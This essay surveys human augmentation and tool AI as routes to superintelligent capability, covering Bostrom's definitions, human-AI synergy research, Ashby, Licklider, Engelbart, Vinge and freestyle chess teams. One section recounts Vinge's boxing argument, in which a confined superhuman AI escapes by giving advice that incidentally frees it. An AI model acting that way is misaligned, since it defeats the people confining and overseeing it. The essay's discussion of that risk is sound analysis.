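# Human augmentation and tool-based AI as routes to superintelligent capability

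## The two routes and how to tell them apart

Human augmentation and tool AI are two ways people might reach superintelligent capability without handing their decisions to a machine. Superintelligent capability means performance far above the best humans in nearly all fields that matter, whoever or whatever produces it. Augmentation, called intelligence amplification in older texts, uses interfaces, methods and workflows to extend what people can do, and keeps human judgement in the process. Tool AI is a separate AI system that produces information or designs for people to use and does not act on its own to achieve goals. Both differ from an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. It is an open question whether either route can reach superintelligent capability, and which is safer. Implants, genetic change and mind uploading fall outside the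 subject because they alter or replace human biology.

### What counts as superintelligent

The usual definition of a superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*). Bostrom (1997) had earlier defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He left open what it consists of, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers, or cultured brain tissue. Neither wording rules out a team of people and machines.

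Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform anything that exists now across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, explains this last form by pointing to the gap between humans and other animals.

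People working with AI come closest to the collective form. The novelist Vernor Vinge counted them as a route to superhuman intelligence in 1993. According to *SRG 4*, the same group's summary of an earlier chapter, Bostrom thought that a large network of people might become superintelligent through better communication channels, better incentives, less bureaucracy and mechanisms that pool information. The simplest mechanism is having more people. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a large accounting firm, which should get through more work than one accountant.

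Adding people helps only with work that can be divided, and those people have to communicate. Ten people looking for one fact online find it a little sooner than one person would, while one person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. How well science scales with more scientists is disputed. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. He had not published the data. A graphene researcher replied that the easy experiments had run out, and that each of his own had been harder than the last. If Goetz is right, AI that sorts and passes on findings could achieve a lot with the existing scientists, but if the graphene researcher is right, science is short of thinking power, and better organisation will not make up for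 that.

Speed is harder to reach with people inside the process. If people do a tenth of the work on a task at human pace, and the steps must follow one another, the whole task would run only ten times faster even if the AI did its share instantly. People and AI together could reach superintelligent quality if the AI supplied thoughts beyond human ability and people used the results, or if new methods let people think what they could not think before. In the first case, people have to accept conclusions they cannot fully follow, and it is unclear how much their judgement then adds.

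Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, which makes it hard to measure the abilities of people who have AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, points out that humans could "reach" superintelligence on any task by first building a superintelligence and then asking it. The paper rules this out by limiting the humans in its comparison to the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The test was written for AI systems, but it can also be applied to a team of people and AI. If the people still did a fifth of the sequential work at the old pace, the team would need at least a fifth of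 the time and would fail on speed, however good its answers.

### Four questions about who does what

A human-AI combination is any arrangement in which a person and an AI system both shape the same result. These arrangements differ in who sets the goal, who generates the options, who chooses among them, and who acts.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new pill lowers blood pressure better than the standard one. Someone has to plan the trial, which means deciding the doses, which patients may join, how many to enrol, how long to follow them, and which hospitals to ask.

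Under augmentation, the company's doctors and statisticians work through the plan with an AI system in a shared workspace. They ask what happens if the trial must detect half the difference in blood pressure, and see at once that it would need about four times as many patients. They raise the age limit. The AI re-estimates recruitment and flags a drug interaction common in older people, and a doctor who has seen it in the clinic rewrites the exclusion rule. Both the people and the AI contribute ideas. The people make dozens of small choices, each of which changes what comes next, and they may end up changing the question they started with.

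With tool AI, the same staff write down the question and the constraints and submit them. The system returns three finished designs, with costs and expected error rates, and stops. The staff pick one or reject all three, and they carry out any design they pick themselves. When Holden Karnofsky coined the term, he used the example of Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user.

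An agent gets the goal, a budget and access to email and the trial database. It drafts the plan, writes to hospitals, signs up those that answer, and, when recruitment lags in one city, moves money to another. It continues until it finishes or someone stops it.

| Question | Augmentation | Tool AI | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | People, who may revise it as they work | People, before the system runs | People set the overall goal; the agent sets the smaller ones under it |
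| Who generates options? | People and AI, in turn | AI | The agent |
| Who chooses? | People, at many small steps | People, among finished outputs | The agent, within its permissions |
| Who acts? | People | People | The agent |

The line between a tool and an agent is fairly clear, because an agent takes over choosing and acting from people. Augmentation and tool AI differ by degree, in how early and how often people make choices. A statistician who queries the design tool forty times in an afternoon and reworks each answer is using it for augmentation.

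Augmentation and tool AI both have a human in the loop, a person who must choose, check or approve at some step before the process continues. An agent can have one too, for example if it must wait for a signature before it contacts a hospital. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, also lists looser kinds of involvement, in which people can step in at any time or can only correct an automated decision afterwards. If software decides on a loan and an employee can only override the decision later, the employee is not in the loop, because the process does not wait for anyone.

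The arrangement in practice can differ from the one on paper. One cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If the trial staff always sign whichever design comes first in the list, the tool is in effect choosing the design. Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability through reliance on a system, has the same effect more slowly, because staff who have not designed a trial themselves for years may no longer be able to tell a good design from a bad one.

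### One model, several roles

None of the four questions is about the software. The same language model can return trial designs on request, work alongside people in a shared document, or run in a loop with permission to send email.

Several classifications of agents rest on this point. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role that remains for the user. There are five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. By the account in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an operator keeps the long-term planning and gets support on demand, whereas an agent that has a mere consultant for a user takes the initiative over long stretches. Collaborators plan and work jointly with the agent and can take over at any point. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent. An observer can read the activity logs and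 press an emergency off switch, and that is all. (The word "consultant" can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* also lists a scheme in which the AI is the consultant and plays a part only when a person calls on it, which is close to tool AI.)

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes autonomy as a deliberate design decision and separates it from agency, which depends on the tools a system can use. A program that can only send reminder letters to patients, but does so all night unsupervised, has high autonomy and low agency. One that can contact any hospital in the country, but asks permission before sending each message, has low autonomy and high agency.

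Capability still matters. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that higher levels of autonomy become attainable as AI grows more general, and a model that loses track of its task after ten minutes makes a poor agent whatever permissions it has. But a model good enough to serve as an agent can also serve as a tool, and a developer can often turn a tool into an agent with a modest amount of extra code. A company that promises to stop at tools is therefore making a commitment about how people will deploy its models, and examining the models alone would not show whether it had kept that commitment.

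### Three thresholds

The claim that people "do better with AI" could mean any of three things. A person using AI may outperform the same person without it. The combination may outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, which is called synergy. Or it may far surpass the best humans in nearly all fields, and only this is superintelligent capability.

Suppose a person scores 70 on a test of 100 cases, an AI system scores 80, and the two together score 76. The combination beats the person by 6 points but falls 4 points short of the AI, so there is no synergy, and the AI alone would be the better choice if only the score mattered.

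This can happen when the person sees the AI's answer before deciding. The AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. The person corrects 6 of its 20 mistakes but also overrules 10 of its right answers, so the final score is 80 + 6 − 10 = 76. Synergy requires more mistakes corrected than right answers overruled. If the two make their mistakes independently, both are wrong in only 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, of cases, so a person who always knew whose answer to trust would score 94, well above the AI's 80.

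In experiments, people and AI working together sometimes outperform both people alone and AI alone, and sometimes don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

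Their review pooled 106 experiments. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 (Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies, and found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the newer analysis came with a score for the AI alone, so the great majority of the comparisons could not be used to test for synergy.

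Both papers use "human augmentation" for a result, a gain over the unaided person, which any of the arrangements above might produce. That gain can be the right thing to measure where law or ethics forbids full automation, or where a person catches rare but very serious errors. The 2024 review also left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone but that they can do together. This omission is unfortunate because those tasks may matter most for superintelligent capability.

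Even clear synergy falls far short of superintelligent capability, because a score of 90 percent on birds measures performance on one narrow task. Genewein and colleagues likewise exclude AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the Go program AlphaGo, because each is superhuman in only one domain. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* applies the same caution to tests that look general, arguing that an excellent result on an IQ test does not justify conclusions about abilities beyond the test.

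A combination could also have superintelligent capability without any synergy. Suppose that in almost every field the best human experts score 50, an AI scores 95, and the AI with people scores 93. The combination far outperforms the best humans, even though the people in it make it slightly worse. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) predicts that in any close union of human and machine, the human will become a "useless bottleneck" as the AI advances and will eventually lose control, at least implicitly.

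Readers of Bostrom's book were already arguing about this in the comments under *SRG 4*. One said that a team of humans with better and better weak AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but said that AI alone would have large gaps, which people would fill. This defence weakens as the gaps close.

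Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as the point at which the gaps close. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, an AI system qualifies when it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They decided against it, partly because it might set the bar much higher if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superintelligent range. They also thought the name could mislead. Even if people could add nothing to the cognitive work, someone would still have to put the system to uses that humans find worthwhile, so people would still set the goal, which is the first of the four questions.

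## 1956 to 1993: machines as extensions of human thinking

One of the oldest proposals in the field, dating from 1956, is that people should only set the goal and leave the rest to machines. By 1993, four writers had worked out most of the ideas behind augmentation, before anyone had an AI system that could test them. All four made claims about capability, but only the last examined safety closely.

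### Intelligence as selection

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, started from the limits of the human brain. IQ tests had found few people above 150 and none above 200, so he did not expect a new Archimedes to solve the problems of a civilisation that had outgrown its members' understanding. The Romans had been short of physical strength in the same way. Breeding stronger slaves would not have helped them much, and the real gain came when Watt's steam engine tapped the power in nature. A modern workman, Ashby reckoned, had a thousand horsepower available and muscles that supplied about a tenth of one. An amplifier with the same ratio for intelligence would give its user an IQ of a million. (The number is a flourish. IQ ranks people against each other, so multiplying it means little.)

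To design such an amplifier he had to define intelligence, and he defined it as selection. Producing answers is easy, because any long enough random sequence contains all of them. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each can be any of 50 symbols, there are 50¹³, or roughly 2⁷³, strings of that length, so about 73 binary digits are enough to pick out the equation. Air molecules veer left or right when they collide. If each turn counts as a binary digit, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, along with every false equation of the same length. A child who learns mathematics stops writing wrong formulas, and so writes fewer formulas than before.

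Ashby argued that a machine can select better than its designer. To the objection that it can select only what its designer made it select, he replied that medieval engineers could have used the same reasoning to prove that no machine would ever multiply a man's strength. A stoker multiplies his strength in two stages. He lifts coal into a furnace, and the burning coal turns the factory's wheels. Neither stage creates energy, but the second draws on a far larger supply. Selection can be amplified in the same way. Someone who needs a plumber and knows only Brown and Green makes a one-bit choice by picking Green. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000).

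The extra bits come from the secretary and from whoever compiled the directory. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) calls this supplementation, and jokes that the basic amplifier is a boy who can lift big weights because his father lifts them for him. The gain can still be measured. A thermostat that takes 1,000 bits of design and then makes 36,500 one-bit corrections in a year amplifies its maker's choices by a factor of about 36. A crane designer knows that the operator's muscles add nothing to the lift, while the man on the quay cares only that the ship gets loaded, and in Ashby's view both are right. Similarly, someone who types one sentence and gets a cure for a disease from an AI system has gained a great deal of capability while contributing very little intelligence.

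Ashby hoped to use his amplifier on society. People would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and no family on less than £500 a year. A control device coupled to the economy would keep making random changes to it and stop only when all the conditions held. The designer would not need to foresee the state in which the system settled, if it ever did. Ashby had built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat, which tried settings from a random list of about 300,000 until four needles stayed in the middle of their dials.

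His theorem covers only what happens if the search ends, and the search could take a very long time. With a thousand quantities to set and a hundred possible values for each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. At one test a second, trying them all would take a number of years nearly 2,000 digits long. If the quantities are independent, the machine can set them one at a time, which takes 100,000 tests, or a little over a day. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often break into nearly independent parts, but conceded that nobody had explored the question properly. His argument therefore shows that amplification is possible, but not whether it would work on these problems, which he cared about most.

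Ashby also suggested searching a model in place of the real thing, as Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. He proposed this to save time, but it also changes who acts. An amplifier coupled to the real economy is an agent, while one coupled to a model is a tool, because it returns a design that people can refuse. Being able to refuse matters for safety because a harmful design could still meet the three conditions. For example, a government that conscripted the unemployed and locked up anyone who looked violent might meet all of them. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared the device to a bulldozer engine, which amplifies the driver's muscles. But a bulldozer driver steers the whole time, whereas Ashby's designer would have nothing more to do once the machine was running.

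### The 85 per cent

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people and computers to interact throughout the work. Computers of the time could not work this way. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer calculates for 47 seconds and prints twenty feet of numbers, but these only suggest a tactic to explore further, and by then the battle is over.

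Apart from the slowness, a computer that solves only fully formulated problems is no use to people who do not yet know what to ask. Licklider thought that many problems are easier to solve by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning along the way. This is still the main argument that augmentation can achieve more than separate tools, and it applies wherever people have to work on the wrong question before they can find the right one.

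J. C. R. Licklider's evidence that machines could help came from a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so the data took several hours to convert before he could see the answer, which he did in a few seconds.

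If a machine had done that 85 percent instantly, Licklider could have done the same thinking in 15 percent of the time, or a little under seven times as fast. That would be a large gain for a scientist, though far short of superintelligence. The true effect could be bigger, because he admitted he often chose problems by whether the clerical work was feasible. It could also be smaller if plotting had helped him understand the data, which his records could not show. He knew a sample of one was inadequate and hoped he was not typical.

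From this he drew a division of labour in which people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results. They would also deal with very unlikely events, which together are too probable to ignore. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and answer questions. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status".

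Licklider distinguished this partnership from two older arrangements. In one, the machine merely extends a person's arm or eye. In the other, engineers try to automate everything, fail, and leave people the remaining work, so a person's job depends entirely on what the machine cannot yet do. Licklider's own division of labour has the same weakness. He had people form hypotheses and judge results because computers in 1960 could only follow programs written in advance, but AI systems now do both. Setting goals looks like an exception because people may want to keep that job however good machines become at it, though Licklider wrote only that people would do it "at least in the early years".

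Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only that people and computers would make the main advances together for a fairly long interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The study group's date proved much too early, which supports his case for a long interim. His concession still limits what augmentation can promise. Unless the partnership reaches superintelligent capability before machines can do without people, people will eventually keep their place in it only for some reason other than performance.

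### Tools for making tools

Licklider had divided the work between a person and a machine. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought the two should be improved as a single system. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) describes an architect at a screen designing a building for a steep site. The computer, which Engelbart calls a "clerk", shows the excavation from any angle and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect moves walls, checks the view from the road and adjusts again. He gains from being able to try an idea and see its consequences quickly, even though the clerk does very little that anyone would call intelligent.

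Engelbart used the term H-LAM/T system for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. The system's abilities form a hierarchy. Writing a memo draws on planning, composing and distributing, each of which draws on simpler skills such as typing a word. The memo may in turn be one step in calling a committee or changing a policy. A person always spends some effort deciding which step comes next, so a computer that helped only with that would still free effort for the work itself.

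Because the levels depend on each other, a change at one affects the others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies any printed line the user sweeps it across. At first it only saves typing. Then the writer finds that they can start a new draft by rearranging old ones, so they can write down thoughts in any order and sort them later. This makes more complicated arguments manageable. Those arguments require new kinds of files and notes, which use abilities of the machine that nobody had needed before. A test that measured only words per minute would miss most of these effects.

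Engelbart had one small experiment to support the idea that tools shape thinking, and it tested a tool worse than the ordinary pencil. His group tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. The writing was slower and less precise, it had to be larger when they hurried, and copying the passage a second time tired the hand. He argued that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and seldom written down a long calculation. This makes the idea plausible, but it does not show how much a tool better than the pencil would add.

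No experiment supports Engelbart's larger figures. In a part of the report that he acknowledged was fiction, a guide named Joe demonstrates the finished system and says that three people working together on it are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Engelbart did seriously expect gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats, and he thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. If he was right, better methods could help people a great deal before they needed more intelligent computers. He concluded that the work could begin without waiting for them.

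To reach such gains, Engelbart recommended giving the first augmentation systems to computer programmers, partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, and partly because the people who build such systems are programmers themselves. Four to six people would make tools for their own work, use them to make better tools, and repeat the process. If they saw no obvious gain after a year or so, they should measure more carefully. A second group would later turn the results into systems for other professions.

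How far such a loop can go depends on what the tools speed up. Suppose the first round of toolmaking takes a year and each new tool cuts the time for the next round by a fifth. The rounds then take 1, 0.8, 0.64 years and so on, and any number of them would fit into five years. But suppose no tool can shorten 15 percent of the first year's work, the share of his time that Licklider had left for actual thinking. Then every round takes at least 0.15 years, about eight weeks, and the loop settles into steady progress.

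Engelbart would have disputed the fixed 15 percent. He argued that better ways of handling symbols lead people to better concepts, which let them organise more powerful ways of handling symbols, so their thinking improves too. The main uncertainty in his case for augmentation is whether thinking improves without limit in an unchanged brain, and neither his brick experiment nor his fictional account resolves it.

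Engelbart's report hardly mentions safety, but two of its details are relevant to it. When Joe defines a new concept, the computer asks him questions, and he describes it as being "in the executive seat". Elsewhere in the report, Engelbart wrote that the computer's internal picture of a problem might be nearly incomprehensible to a person except in very small pieces, and that the user would see only views drawn from it. He presented both as conveniences, which they were with a 1962 computer, because a person could check what it did. With a much more capable system, a person could take part in the work all day and still depend on the machine to determine what to look at and what to decide next.

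### Faster minds and different minds

By 1993 the question had changed from whether machines could help people think to what would happen once something surpassed human thinking. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030, after which progress would be too fast for anyone to foresee. He listed four possible sources: AI, large computer networks together with their users, very close interfaces between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, the term Engelbart had adapted from Ashby.

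Vinge thought human augmentation was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people, so building on human abilities should be easier than working out what people are and then building a machine that is all of that. He noted that such work was going on anyway, often among developers who did not see it as a step towards superhuman intelligence. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also cited the chemist Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an add-on to growing crystals.

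The crystal story could equally serve as a warning, since the add-on replaced its host. The argument from evolution is stronger, but it concerns where development starts. The early lead gained by starting from a human brain is little evidence about whether people can still contribute once the machine half has improved a thousandfold. The argument also assumes that engineers must understand the mind before they can build one. Developers have since made very capable AI without that understanding, by training large models on human writing. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), Vinge himself mentioned the "teaching" of machines as a possible way round the difficulty of writing the software.

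Most of the projects he proposed left human biology unchanged. He wanted software that let human intuition guide searches normally left to machines, artists working jointly with graphics programs, and chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, a format players soon tried. For decision support, he wanted augmentation in place of tool AI. He complained that existing systems were too much like oracles, and said users should guide the program as much as it informed them. He also proposed software to keep meetings on topic and separate members' expertise from their egos. He thought the Internet, which he saw as a single tool made of machines and millions of people, was advancing fastest of these projects.

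How far such projects could go depends on what kind of superhuman intelligence they produce. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce a single human insight. The two kinds correspond roughly to what Bostrom later called speed and quality superintelligence. The original symposium text, Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adds that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result, an aside that the later version dropped.

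Having a machine take over the clerical work that Licklider said filled about 85 percent of his thinking time would make the same mind faster. Engelbart hoped to change how people think by giving them new concepts and methods. Written numerals and algebra offer some support for his view, since they let people follow arguments that nobody could follow without them. But Vinge thought that a central feature of strongly superhuman minds would be the ability to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, including by copying and merging parts of a self. People whose biology is unchanged cannot do that. If he was right, only the machines in a human-machine team could be strongly superhuman, and the people would use their results.

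### No clearly safer path

Vinge did not think that keeping a superhuman AI as a separate source of answers would be safe either. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines and examine and use their output. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters is about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. In the symposium version, the prisoner escapes by giving "helpful advice" that incidentally sets it free, so limiting the machine to answering questions would not be enough to keep people safe. The argument depends on the prisoner wanting to leave, so it is much weaker for a system that has no aims of its own, if developers can build one that is also superhuman.

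He thought rules built into the machine would fail for another reason. Any rules strict enough to work would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the dangerous ones. The same pressure applies to augmentation, because once people slow the work down more than they improve it, a company or army that keeps them in the process will lose to one that does not.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would offer "some clearly safer approaches," but after going through the proposals, he wrote that he had not found any. He was sure only that they should be considered and might give people more options.

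One of Vinge's worries was that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". How serious this is depends on who can get the technology. A system that only a few companies or governments can afford might create such an elite, unlike a word processor that everyone has. Concentrated power is also a worry about present-day AI. Even shared systems can favour those who run them. Vinge said that in politics his meeting software would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

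He also worried about human nature. Millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly, and an amplified person would keep that habit while gaining far more power to act on it. He wrote that a creature built from nothing might possibly be much more benign, which reverses the usual assumption that including people makes a system safer. But he gave no reason to expect that a new mind would care about people at all. AI developers also have not built from nothing in his sense, because a model trained on human writing may pick up some of the same competitiveness.

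## 1998 onwards: chess teams of humans and computers

Five years after Vinge proposed chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, players began the first long-running test of whether such teams beat both humans and computers playing alone. Chess suits this test because every game produces a score, and humans, chess programs (or engines) and teams of both can all play one another.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a format he called advanced chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that each player had a PC running an engine of his choice and a database of a few million games. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov's explanation was that the engines caught tactical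 mistakes for both players, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. The match had only six games and no engine played alone, so it could not show whether a player with an engine was stronger than the engine alone. It does suggest that the same tool can help a weaker player more than a stronger one.

### The amateurs of 2005

In 2005 the chess server Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that let entrants use any engines, books or human advisers. Teams of people and engines, called centaurs, competed against engines playing alone. The favourite was Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. Its 16-processor version, playing without human help, scored 3.5 points from 8 games and went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). A 32-processor version with some human intervention scored 4, though its developers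 had installed new software two days before. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only unaided engine left was "completely outclassed" by a grandmaster with a weaker machine, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005).

The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that some of the grandmasters in the field were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the Elo system, which converts rating differences into expected scores, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about one point in 300 games. In the final, Cramton and Stephen beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2.5 to 1.5.

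The pair described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran three computers and usually picked at most three candidate moves, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man investigated different lines, then they compared the evaluations of engines whose tendencies they knew well. In the decisive game, they prepared an unusual 16th move that Stephen had found in a correspondence game. At move 23, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved the queen instead, so that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before advancing his centre pawns, and they won.

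Kasparov drew the general lesson that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, strong players with machines but a worse process. The tournament supports him fairly well, since the amateurs also finished a full point ahead of everyone else in both the qualifier and the main event. But they were weak only at unaided chess. Stephen had already played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, so he may have been one of the most experienced people there at computer-assisted chess. Their process was a skill that took years to acquire, and opponents could acquire it too. In June 2007 an entry under the same team name came 54th of 112.

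In *Freestyle* (2008), Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the tournaments, found that the winners of the first seven all had strong hardware, good opening preparation and advanced knowledge of engines. Only three had an international master or grandmaster on the team. Skill with engines evidently mattered more than a chess title, but because every winner also had fast computers, we can't tell from these results how much of their success came from good process rather than hardware.

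### When overruling the engine pays

Engines measure an advantage in pawns. Suppose that when a person overrules the engine, a correct override gains 0.1 pawn and a wrong one loses 0.5. If the person is right with probability *p*, overriding helps on average only when

0.1*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must exceed 0.5/0.6, or about 83 percent. Someone who is right four times in five sounds like a useful adviser, but five overrides would gain 0.4 pawn and lose 0.5. For any gain G and loss L, the person has to be right more than L/(G + L) of the time.

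With a stronger engine, the person must be right more often, because the engine's moves are already closer to the best ones and correcting them gains less. If the gain falls to 0.02 pawns and the loss stays at 0.5, the person must be right 96 percent of the time. The loss is unlikely to shrink, since an opponent with an equally strong engine will punish a bad move.

Good overrides also become harder to find. Suppose a person could improve on the engine's move in 20 positions out of 100, spots 15 of them, and wrongly intervenes in 3 of the other 80. Then 15 of the 18 overrides are right, or 83 percent, which is just enough to break even. Now suppose a better engine leaves only 4 positions to improve. With the same skill, the person spots 3 and wrongly intervenes in 3 or 4 of the other 96. At most half of the overrides are now right, while breaking even requires 96 percent.

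Careful checking can filter out bad overrides before they are played, which is probably much of what the amateurs' process achieved. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a missed chance for such checking in a later tournament. Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check at move 34, but several engines rated the resulting position as a draw. He trusted them and ended up in a level endgame. In later tests, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly above other moves, but the engine Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute once someone entered the next few obvious moves. Günes could therefore have found the win without out-calculating the engines, by having one of them analyse a promising line from a few moves further on.

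### When the human contribution faded

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, divides the history of human-computer chess teams into stages. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used engines to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the play to the engines and choosing among their suggestions. From around 2007, in Gwern's account, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people's main remaining role was preparing openings. Gwern cites this as evidence that agents will displace tools in general.

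The tournament records fit this order, but the date is less clear. An engine playing alone had already won the main stage of a freestyle event in 2006, though not the final. A copy of the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors under the name Mission Control, did the same in June 2007. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half the field let their engines play automatically and that five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engine-only, so engines alone were qualifying about as often as teams.

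Teams still did better in the final, taking the first four places while Mission Control came sixth (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In the first round, the English player Nick Carlin's team led Mission Control into an opening it had not prepared for, then set up an attack that depended on a sacrifice several moves later. Mission Control detected the sacrifice too late and resigned at move 26. But one of the three entrants who tied for second had played only two of his nine games as a centaur, so even this final was not clear evidence in favour of human involvement.

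From the next tournament, the organisers made everyone enter moves by hand because there had been too many crashes and disconnections when engines played automatically. This put a human in the loop at every move, even in entries where the person only copied the engine's choices and could affect the play only by clicking on the wrong square.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a much stronger engine from 2013 to compare the quality of moves in 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with those in 849 performances by engines in other events. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 engine's choice of move. On the average size of errors, they did slightly worse than the engines, largely because one series of engine matches had longer time limits. The freestyle group also included engines playing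 alone, so the comparison understates or overstates the human contribution by an unknown amount.

The clearest comparison comes from 2014, seven years after Gwern's date. After 18 rounds of that year's Freestyle Battle, Nickel counted 96 games between teams and engines playing alone. The teams had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5, an advantage of about 40 Elo points. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a gap that wide would occur about one time in ten if a coin toss had settled each game that was won or lost. The teams had no advantage over the engine with the most powerful hardware, winning 4 games against it, losing 4 and drawing 22.

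Nickel noticed that 20 of the teams' 24 wins came with White, and concluded that their advantage lay mainly in the openings. The split by colour is not enough evidence for this. Teams scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, but engines also scored 56 percent with White, so most of the difference was the ordinary benefit of moving first.

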